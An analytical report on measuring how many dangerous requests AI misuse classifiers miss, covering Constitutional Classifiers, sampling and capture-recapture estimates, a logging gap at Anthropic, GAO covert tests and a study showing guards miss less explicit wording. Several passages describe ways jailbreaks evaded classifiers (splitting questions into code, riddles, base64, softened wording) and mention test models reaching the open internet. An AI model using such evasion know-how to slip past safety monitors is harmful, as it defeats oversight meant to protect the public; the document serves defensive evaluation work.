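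Suppose that the first classifier has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the second has 95% and 1%. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

combined recall = 0.99 × 0.95 = 94%

combined false-positive rate = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%

| | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 99 | about 500,000 | about 1 in 5,000 |
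| Flagged by both | 94 | about 5,000 | about 1 in 54 |

This system catches more dangerous requests than the single classifier with 90% recall and raises half as many false alarms, but its precision is still below 2%. It mainly saves computation, because the second classifier processes only 5% of the traffic. If the second classifier uses 50 times as much computation per request as the first, the pair uses an average of 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units per request, compared with 50 for running the second classifier on everything.

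Independence here means that harmless requests that fool the first classifier are no more likely than other harmless requests to fool the second, and that dangerous requests the first classifier misses are no more likely than other dangerous requests to be missed by the second. This is doubtful, because a harmless question about how anthrax spores survive in soil could look suspicious to both classifiers, especially if the developer trained them on the same examples. In the worst case, every harmless request that fools the second classifier also fools the first. The combined false-positive rate is then 1% instead of 0.05%, or 100,000 false alarms a day instead of 5,000. Overlap between the classifiers' misses hardly affects recall, which has to be between 94% and 95% because the first classifier misses only one dangerous request in a hundred.

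That limit holds only while people keep sending the same kinds of request. If someone finds a wording that the first classifier scores as safe, the request never reaches the second classifier, however good the second one is. Recall for that wording then depends only on the first classifier, which uses the least compute.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published an account of how it reduced its classifiers' false-positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. A language model used the list to write training examples, which the team varied by translating, paraphrasing and adding known jailbreaks. One classifier scored the user's prompt, and another scored the reply as the model produced it.

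The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a dangerous field. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No participant reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was impractical as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would be 4.4 million refusals in the example with 10 million requests.

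For a later version, which covered chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. The guarded model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of types kept out of the training data. The model alone blocked 14%, so the 95% includes some requests it would have refused without the classifier. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. False positives increased more for chemistry questions, so chemists would see a larger rise in refusals than the average user.

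The amount of computation required led to work on first stages that need less. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested probes on the model's internal activity and copies of the model with only the last layer or layers retrained. They compared the methods at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because good average performance at higher rates would be of little use in deployment. When used as first stages, the best probe and the version with one retrained layer reduced computation by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance.

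Some of these two-stage systems did slightly better than the second-stage classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, with the first stage removing many harmless requests that the second would have wrongly flagged, but few dangerous ones. They warn that the gain may disappear if attackers can easily find prompts that do not trigger the first stage. Nobody had yet attacked these classifiers directly.

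*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the 2025 system. People had found two ways around the older system: scattering a harmful question through an innocent text, such as computer code, and having the model reassemble it, or having the model answer in riddles or code words that looked harmless to a classifier that read only the reply. The new classifiers score the reply together with the prompt.

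In the final version, a probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from a small Claude model. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). OpenAI also uses two tiers, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note, but its first tier looks for a topic, such as biology, rather than signs of an attack.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
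|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it drew out answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's on more than five of eight target questions. The fall in cost is large and clear, but the evidence on security is weaker. The rate in the last row is based on one discovered vulnerability, and a second would have made it higher than the rates for the two systems above it. The counts also depend on who was attacking. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

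On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the small classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. So the probe adds information, but its errors are not independent of the classifier's. They can't be independent in the final system, because both stages use the probe's score.

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries. If 1 in 100,000 queries was dangerous, precision could not have exceeded 2%, even with perfect recall. Prevalence cannot exceed 0.05% divided by recall. With 90% recall, at most about 1 query in 1,800 was dangerous, but with 10% recall it could have been as many as 1 in 200. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report no recall for live traffic, and the low flag rate is compatible with either recall figure.

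## How can anyone count the requests a classifier missed?

In 1985, Blair and Maron reported on two lawyers who had badly misjudged how much their searches were missing. The lawyers were defending a company in a large lawsuit and used an IBM search system called STAIRS, which held about 40,000 documents (some 350,000 pages). They needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each question. Paralegals ran the searches, and the lawyers read the results and asked for more until they stated in writing that they were satisfied. Across 40 questions, average recall was 20% and average precision was 79%.

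STAIRS users saw only the documents it returned, most of which were useful. Blair and Maron wondered whether the lawyers had mistaken high precision for high recall. Searches that the lawyers accepted without revision had 85% precision, compared with 79% overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the lawyers ran the searches themselves on five questions, their average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, but that difference was not significant either.

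To estimate recall, Blair and Maron had to find relevant documents that no search had returned. Fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most questions, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large. They sampled instead from parts of the collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. Blair and Maron didn't count relevant documents elsewhere, so the 20% is a maximum. Ten years later, in *STAIRS redux*, Blair (1996) returned to the method and discussed five major types of uncertainty in estimates of recall.

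This problem is harder for an AI developer. If 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous, such requests are 2,000 times rarer than documents that make up 2% of a collection.

### Why deployment logs don't give recall

Staff who review flagged requests learn which were dangerous and which were false alarms, which is enough to calculate precision. Nobody labels the unflagged requests, so the developer knows how many there are but not how many are dangerous. If the developer calculated recall from the labeled requests alone, it would be 100% for any classifier that caught at least one dangerous request, because the calculation would include only the dangerous requests that the classifier flagged.

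Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test and 100 of them have the disease. The test is positive for 80 of the sick people and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors then biopsy everyone who tested positive, but only one in ten of the 830 who tested negative. The 83 biopsies in the negative group find 2 of the 20 cases the test missed. Among people who had a biopsy, the test seems to have caught 80 of 82 cases, or 98%, though its real recall is 80%. Its false-positive rate seems to be 90 out of 171, or 53%, but is really 10%.

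The correction is to count each biopsied person with a negative test as ten people, which turns the 2 missed cases back into 20. This works only if the doctors chose those people at random. If they chose the ones with worrying symptoms, multiplying by ten would overestimate the number of missed cases.

Anthropic's reports on misuse it has disrupted have the same bias, because they include only cases the company found. If a later report contains more cases, misuse may have increased, or the company may have become better at finding it.

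### Checking a random sample of unflagged requests

The direct way to correct for verification bias is to label a random sample of unflagged requests. Lawyers who use software to sort documents for a lawsuit do the same with the documents that the software set aside, and they call the share that turns out to be relevant "elusion". For a classifier, elusion is the share of unflagged requests that are dangerous, and it gives an estimate of recall:

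recall = catches / (catches + elusion × number of unflagged requests)

In the example with 10 million requests a day, the 10 misses are among about 9.99 million unflagged requests, so elusion is about 1 in a million. The chance that a random sample of n unflagged requests contains no misses is

(1 − elusion)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n × elusion)

For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the chance of finding none has to be 5%. The sample size n is then about 3 divided by the elusion, or 3 million requests. If the whole sample comes from a single day, 2.6 million are enough, because the sample is then a quarter of that day's traffic. Checking 3 million requests at one a minute would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

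Even then, the estimate would be rough. If the sample of 3 million contains exactly one miss, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 83% to nearly 100%. If the sample contains none, the developer can still calculate an upper limit on the number of misses. The table assumes 90 confirmed catches a day and uses the same 95% confidence level.

| Unflagged requests checked, no misses found | Elusion could be as high as | Misses per day could be as high as | Recall could be as low as |
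|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 300 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 30 | 75% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 90% |

A developer could truthfully say that its staff had read 10,000 unflagged requests and found nothing dangerous, even if the classifier's recall were only 3%. Sampling can still reveal a complete failure. If the classifier stopped working and missed all 100 dangerous requests a day, a sample of 300,000 unflagged requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

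The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the sample labels it correctly. If a reviewer wrongly labels 1 harmless request in 10,000 as dangerous, a sample of 3 million produces 300 mistaken finds and about 3 real ones. A second person can reread those 303 requests, so this kind of error is manageable. For the same reason, a language model could do the first reading, with people checking only the requests it picks out. It is harder to correct for dangerous requests that the reviewer misses, because nobody rereads the requests that the reviewer passed. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the dangerous requests in the sample, estimated elusion is half of what it should be. This is a realistic worry, because requests that got past the classifier are likely to be hard to recognize.

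### Sampling where misses are likely

Blair and Maron's shortcut also works for classifiers, because reviewers can use the classifier's scores to choose where to look. Suppose 8 of the 10 daily misses are among the 100,000 unflagged requests with the highest scores. Elusion in that group is 1 in 12,500, and a sample of about 37,000 from it, taken over many days, has a 95% chance of containing at least one miss. A sample from all unflagged requests would have to be about 80 times as large to have the same chance.

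The developer still has to sample requests outside the high-scoring group, or, like Blair and Maron, it will get only a maximum for recall. It can check a smaller share of these requests and give each miss it finds more weight. If it checks 40% of the high-scoring group and finds 3 misses, each counts as 2.5 misses, so the estimate for that group is 7.5. If it also checks 100,000 of the remaining 9.89 million requests, each miss it finds there counts as about 99.

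The second sample will usually contain no misses, and estimated recall will be 90 / 97.5, or 92%. About one time in fifty it will contain one, and the estimate will drop to 90 / 196, or 46%. The method is right on average, but a developer that uses it once will probably get a figure that is slightly too high, with a small chance of getting one that is much too low and being tempted to explain it away.

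The savings depend on missed requests scoring fairly high. But an effective disguise makes a dangerous request score like a harmless one, as the added string of characters did in the test by Tehabsim and colleagues. The developer can use other signs of risk, such as an account's earlier flags or the topic of the conversation, but each choice is a guess about what the missed requests look like.

### Comparing two detectors

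Biologists have a way of counting animals that they can't see all at once. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. The method is called capture-recapture, and it needs two detectors instead of two catches:

estimated number of dangerous requests = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

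The total number of dangerous requests can be estimated from the overlap between two detectors, without reading the unflagged traffic. Suppose detector A catches 90 dangerous requests, detector B catches 60, and both catch 54 of the same requests. The estimated total is 90 × 60 / 54 = 100. A's estimated recall is therefore 90%, which is also the share of B's catches that A catches. Together the detectors catch 96 different requests, so about 4 get past both.

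As with two classifiers in a row, this estimate depends on the detectors being independent. If there were really 200 dangerous requests, and people had disguised 100 of them so well that neither detector could catch any, the detectors' catches and the 90% estimate would be the same as before, but A's real recall would be 45%. Two classifiers trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same requests in this way. The estimate can also be too low. If A blocks a request before the model answers and B reads only answers, B can't catch what A caught, so the overlap is too small and A's recall looks worse than it is.

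A recent Anthropic paper, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), measures this kind of overlap between Claude's assessments of its own conversations and a stronger classifier's flags. Right after Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

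The 78% is recall only if the stronger classifier's flags are a fair sample of all harmful conversations. Suppose its flags were all correct but covered only 80% of the harmful conversations. Self-assessment would then have caught 62% of all harmful conversations if it caught none of the remaining 20%, and 82% if it caught all of them. The figure for high-priority conversations depends on the same assumption.

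Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is good evidence that Anthropic's earlier detectors were missing misuse, though it doesn't measure their recall. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that has persuaded the model to cooperate may also affect its judgement of the conversation. This is a reason to compare self-assessment with a detector that doesn't run on the same model when counting misses.

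Developers can also look for missed requests by comparing groups of conversations. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that summarizes conversations and clusters similar ones, so that staff can see patterns of use without reading individual chats. Anthropic compared the clusters that Clio rated as concerning with those that its existing classifiers flagged. The two mostly agreed, and the disagreements pointed to classifier errors. The classifiers had missed some harmful content when users asked Claude to translate it, and they had flagged harmless conversations, including job seekers' questions about their own résumés and discussions of fights in Dungeons & Dragons.

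A comparison like this can reveal a kind of request that a classifier handles badly, which may help the people fixing it more than a single figure for recall. But Clio needs many similar conversations to form a cluster, so it is poor at finding the one person in millions who asks about a pathogen. Anthropic later added hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes interactions, then summarizes the summaries, and flags those that may be harmful. The model has a list of potential harms, along with instructions to flag overtly harmful use that the list doesn't describe. This reduces one source of shared blind spots, since a detector limited to a list can't find misuse that the list's writers didn't foresee.

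### Searching old logs with a stronger model

Developers can also run a better detector over traffic that an earlier one has handled. The better detector can take longer, because no user is waiting for an answer, and it can use a model that did not exist when the conversations took place. In May 2025, Anthropic said it used more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks. It also paid outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them.

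One such search was prompted by an eleven-month gap in which Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed the gap. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use caused it by turning off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The log would have been empty whether or not anyone had asked anything dangerous.

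The contractors were not an especially safe group either. Outside vendors had vetted them, and the Risk Report says many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026.

None of this would have affected a recall figure from a test set, because the classifier itself worked. Recall for the whole system depends on how many dangerous requests reach a classifier at all:

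system recall = share of dangerous requests that the classifier processes × the classifier's recall on those requests

If 5% of dangerous requests arrive by a route with no classifier, a recall of 90% falls to 85.5% across all dangerous requests. The loss could be much larger if people looking for help with a weapon found out about the route. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) similarly thinks that someone who claimed to have got around the classifiers would quite likely have avoided them altogether instead of finding a jailbreak.

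Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse in its search of the raw transcripts with Claude Sonnet 5. Besides the 62 transcripts already mentioned, staff read 30 randomly chosen transcripts from red-teaming exercises. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

How reassuring this is depends on Sonnet 5's own recall, which The Next Web does not report. If the search caught 90% of dangerous conversations and there were two, it had a 1% chance of missing both. At a recall of 50%, it would miss all four of four such conversations about 6% of the time, and at 10%, it would miss all 28 of 28 about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the misses are independent, but one careful person who used the same disguise in several conversations could get them all past the search.

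Anthropic could use the contractors' traffic to estimate the search's recall. Sonnet 5 flagged 378 transcripts from red-teaming exercises. If Anthropic knew how many red-teaming transcripts contained dangerous questions, it could calculate what share the model had found. The estimate would be good for requests worded like a red-teamer's, but less accurate for requests from someone trying not to attract attention.

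The discovery also changed Anthropic's view of its earlier assessments. Its February 2026 Risk Report, published while the classifiers were still off, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. It also now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely to exist. This is sensible, because a search of old logs covers only the places where somebody thought to look. An outside tip revealed another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks they could use the powerful Mythos Preview with no biology classifiers blocking requests.

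Anthropic has done an even larger search for a different problem. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet. These were failures in testing, not misuse by customers, but thezvi's commentary points out that the company had not noticed them until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

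All such searches need stored conversations. Anthropic has agreed to keep no data from some business customers, so it can't search their old traffic again with a better model. In November 2026 it began a public beta of a system for these customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes the system as a way to find misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

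### Sending requests that are known to be dangerous

A developer can also write dangerous requests itself and count how many the classifier flags. Unlike the other methods, this doesn't require working out which real requests were dangerous. With 1,000 such requests, the developer can measure a recall of 90% to within about 2 percentage points. This assumes that the written requests resemble the ones people send, and choosing them well is difficult.

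*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested commercial detectors in 2025 on 11 categories of harm and 3 families of jailbreak. Some detectors recognized known jailbreaks but caught almost none of the harmful questions that testers asked directly or encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. General-purpose language models did much better when simply asked whether a question was harmful. The models in that test are now old, but a detector's recall can still range from high to almost zero depending on how the test requests are worded.

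A developer can also send test requests through the live system from ordinary accounts on every platform. These requests show whether the classifier is running, whether its flags reach the log and whether anyone reads them. Sending one biology question through the contractors' platforms and checking whether it was flagged could have exposed Anthropic's gap in May 2025 without a search through 133 million exchanges.

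Outside testers are useful because they don't share the developer's assumptions about what an attack looks like. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing tests of its systems by American and British government institutes. According to thezvi's commentary, the Risk Report shows that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods are. If a weak team of testers finds few weaknesses, that is therefore not evidence that a classifier has high recall.

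The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Two produced information about an explosive device, and the other two about an attack on the electrical grid. The testers' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals and suspended accounts, but the testers got around them with common techniques. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the information was viable.

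These results don't measure recall. GAO tested each platform as a whole, so the results don't separate a classifier's misses from failures of the model's own training. There were also only four tests, but if testers like these succeeded less than 47% of the time, the chance of four successes in a row would be below 5%. The companies have changed their products since the spring, so the rate could be different now.

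OpenAI counted its failures differently. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy. By that count, fewer than 1% were failures, although GAO had obtained what it was looking for. The 325 responses can't be used to calculate recall either, because the testers may have asked many harmless questions. To calculate recall from such a test, someone would have to decide which prompts a classifier should have flagged.

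## Which requests should recall be measured on?

A classifier's recall depends on which dangerous requests it is measured on, and it can differ greatly between two reasonable test sets. Test sets vary in topic, language and severity, and in how many of their requests the AI model would refuse anyway.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses 900 of them by itself. The other 100 are answered requests, which the model would comply with if no classifier stopped it.

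| | Refused by the model | Answered by the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Recall | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |

The developer can truthfully report a recall of 89.5%, yet 60 of the 100 requests that the model would answer get through. Overall recall is an average that gives each group a weight equal to its share of the test set:

overall recall = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

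If the classifier caught none of the answered requests, overall recall would still be 85.5%.

The model answers 10% of dangerous requests and the classifier misses 10.5%, yet 6% get past both, because the classifier is much worse at catching the requests that the model answers. Multiplying the two rates would give only about 1%. Suppose a second classifier flags 700 of the 900 refused requests and 80 of the 100 answered ones. Its overall recall is lower, at 78%, but it misses only 20 of the answered requests, compared with 60 for the first classifier.

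### Recall on refused and answered requests

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this gap with 647 harmful requests from three public test sets. Each request had three versions that differed only in how explicit the wording was. Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight replies complied. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in their most explicit version and 340 in their least explicit one.

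Karne then ran seven classifiers on the same requests. Four were guards, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe. Two were probes on Gemma's internal activity, one reading only the end of the request and the other, an attention probe, weighing all of it. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares Gemma's internal activity on a request with its average activity on known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. These are the results for the least explicit wording:

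| Classifier | Recall on 307 refused requests | Recall on 340 answered requests | AUROC, all 647 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 0.86 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 0.83 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 0.92 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 0.91 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 0.70 |

All seven classifiers had lower recall on the answered requests. The gap is small for gpt-oss-safeguard here, but on the middle version its recall was 78% on refused requests and 39% on the 71 answered ones. The choice of set also changes which classifier ranks first, since the attention probe has the highest recall on refused requests but the fifth highest on answered ones.

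AUROC does little to reveal this. The attention probe has a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard but caught less than half as many answered requests. An AUROC of 0.92 means that a random dangerous request scores higher than a random harmless one 92% of the time, but at this threshold the classifier flags a request only if it scores higher than 99% of the harmless ones.

Gemma refused 344 requests in their most explicit version but answered them in a less explicit one. Lowering the threshold helped the four guards catch more of these, but even at a false-positive rate of 10%, they missed more than a third on average.

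Combining classifiers helped even less. At a 1% false-positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of the 344 requests, the fewest of any single classifier. When a flag from either classifier counted, the best pair missed 108, but its false-positive rate was 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne held the pairs to a combined rate of 1%, no pair using this either-flag rule beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging two classifiers' scores beat it for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133, while all seven classifiers together missed 184. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two classifiers missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Small differences between these counts may not mean much, because gpt-oss-safeguard changed its verdict on roughly a fifth of requests from one run to the next, so Karne had to use the majority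 verdict from three runs.

According to Karne, the model and the classifiers fail to recognize the same kinds of harmful requests because both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne measured the average change in Qwen3Guard's internal activity between the least and most explicit versions of a request. Adding that change to the guard's activity on other requests, without altering their text, raised the share of answered requests that it flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect, while a change measured only on harmless requests raised the share to 96%. This is strong evidence that the guard relies on wording, though Karne ran the test on only one guard.

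The gap does not seem to arise because the model answers milder requests, which the classifiers would be right to flag less often. Two automated graders compared the model's answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344 requests both rated at least one answer harmful. The gap also appeared in all eight categories of harm when Karne pooled the results of the four guards.

The study covers only single messages in English and none of the classifiers that Anthropic or OpenAI run on their own products. It also provides little evidence about biological weapons, because Karne had to drop 29 of the original requests, most of them biological, after the language model that wrote the different versions refused them.

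### Retraining a guard

Karne also tried to fix Qwen3Guard by training it on 450 of the harmful requests, together with harmless ones. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard again flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts. Gemma had answered the least explicit version of 105 of the 197 requests left for testing.

| Training data | Recall on answered requests | False alarms: ordinary prompts | False alarms: less explicit prompts | False alarms: prompts with alarming words |
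|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original guard) | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 42% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three versions | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three versions | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words | 88% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training on all three versions of the harmful requests raised recall to 98%, but the guard also learned to associate inexplicit wording with danger and flagged 16% of harmless prompts worded that way. Adding three versions of harmless requests to the training data mostly fixed this.

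The remaining problem was false alarms on harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. In the last row, Karne added more of these prompts and penalized the guard for changing its scores on harmless text. The guard still flagged 4.8% of them, twelve times the original rate. Similarly, Llama Guard 3's recall on answered requests rose from 5% to 90%, but its false alarm rate on prompts with alarming words rose from 1.6% to 13.3%.

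Training the guard on safe prompts that resemble harmful ones can reduce such false alarms, but it can also lower recall. When Karne added 1,350 of these prompts from an existing test set to the harmful requests as first written, recall on answered requests fell to 3.5%. A developer who checked only false alarms would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in recall.

The retrained guard is clearly better than the original for a developer whose users seldom write prompts with alarming words, because its false-positive rate on ordinary prompts stayed near 1%. A company that serves programmers or emergency physicians, who may use such words in their routine work, would have to check its own traffic before choosing.

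### Is it worth flagging a request that the model refuses?

Karne's claim that catching a request the model would refuse anyway "adds nothing" goes too far, partly because refusals are unreliable. A model that answers a certain request one time in ten has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of refusing it eight times in a row. So Karne probably counted some requests as refused that Gemma would sometimes answer.

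Flags also help a developer find accounts to review. Someone who finds a wording that works may have tried others first, and the four guards caught between 77% and nearly 100% of the refused requests in their most explicit version. A flag at that point lets the developer review the account before the person gets an answer. This works only if the person starts with an explicit request and the developer acts in time, so it is least useful against careful people.

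The set of answered requests also changes with the model. Qwen3-32B, a second model that Karne tested, answered 482 of the least explicit requests, while Gemma answered 340. A company that sells a classifier to many customers can't know which models it will protect. In *BELLS-O*, a comparison of 33 misuse detectors, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) argue that detectors should block anything that could be dangerous, whether or not the attempt would work on a particular model.

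A developer needs both overall recall and recall on answered requests. Overall recall is a fair measure of a classifier whose flags lead to account reviews, but recall on answered requests is the better measure of one meant to withhold dangerous help. Recall on answered requests is also practical to measure, since eight replies to each of 647 requests come to 5,176 replies, and a language model can do most of the judging.

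Models and classifiers don't fail on exactly the same requests. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 comparison of commercial detectors, reports that models sometimes answer requests that they label harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. A separate judgement, even from the same model, can therefore catch requests that the model would answer.

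### Differences in topic and policy

Averaging recall over topics can hide as much as averaging it over refused and answered requests. The BELLS test set, used in the 2025 comparison, has 30 plainly worded harmful questions in each of 11 categories. When researchers asked GPT-4 to label the questions, it flagged all 30 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 9 of the 30 in the expert advice category. Its average recall over the 11 categories was about 85%, which understates its result on weapons and greatly overstates its result on expert advice. Even the perfect result on weapons is less certain than it looks, because a classifier with a recall of 90% would flag all 30 questions about 4% of the time.

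BELLS also combines its results into a single score:

BELLS score = ¼ × recall on jailbreaks + ¼ × recall on direct requests + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

A detector called LLM Guard caught about 80% of the jailbreaks and almost none of the direct requests, and it raised no false alarms on the harmless prompts. It scored 0.70, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.50, so the score overstates how well LLM Guard would work for a developer whose users mostly ask directly.

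*GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and cybersecurity. Llama Guard 4's recall was 76% on cybersecurity and 4% on requests that broke rules based on the EU's AI Act. The 4% reflects both a weakness in the guard and a difference in policy, since Llama Guard models judge text against a fixed list of general risks. On rules for Instagram, the average F1 across all the guards was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for misrepresenting one's identity.

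The measured recall of Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version depends heavily on the test set. Waibl and colleagues tested it only on clear cases and counted its middle verdict, "controversial", as a flag. It caught 94.9% of 1,100 harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. In Karne's test, its recall was 99% on the most explicit requests and 26% on the answered requests with the least explicit wording. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 language settings. Its recall was 44% on simple requests and 4% on less explicit versions with more context.

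The lowest of these figures may partly reflect flaws in the test. Human annotators agreed with only 82% of a sample of BabelSafe's labels, and Qwen3Guard classified the requests without seeing the rules they broke. A version of gpt-oss-safeguard that received the relevant rule with each request had a recall of 94% on the simple requests and 72% on the less explicit ones.

### Language and authorship

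A drop in recall on a multilingual test may have a cause other than language. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial safety service, found a recall of 88.6% on harmful English text and no lower recall on Ukrainian or mixed-language text. Recall depended more on which AI model wrote the test cases. It was 94% on cases by Claude and 68% on cases by Qwen, but the 68% figure is very uncertain because Qwen wrote only 28 of the harmful cases.

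On a test by Waibl and colleagues, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, beating every other system by a wide margin. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of the test requests. After a model from outside the comparison paraphrased those requests, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed. A developer may therefore overestimate recall if it uses its own model both to write test requests and to detect them.

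### Easy and hard harmless examples

The harmless prompts in a test also affect recall, because developers use them to set the threshold. At the thresholds Karne set to flag 1% of the WildChat prompts, the classifiers flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another collection of real conversations. When Karne raised the thresholds so that only 1% of the second collection was flagged, Qwen3Guard's misses rose from 245 to 330 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded less explicitly. Both collections came from ordinary users, and neither is clearly the better choice.

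Test authors can also deliberately make the harmless examples hard to classify. Kang and colleagues rewrote dangerous examples into safe ones on the same subject, so that a guard couldn't rely on the topic. On social media rules, the guards' precision averaged 70% and their recall 48%. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards avoiding false alarms, and misses were indeed more common than false alarms. But half of the examples were dangerous, so these averages imply a false-positive rate of roughly 0.48 × 0.30 / 0.70, or about 20%. At that rate, the guards did not avoid false alarms very well. The rate should be far lower on ordinary traffic, because few users write safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones this closely.

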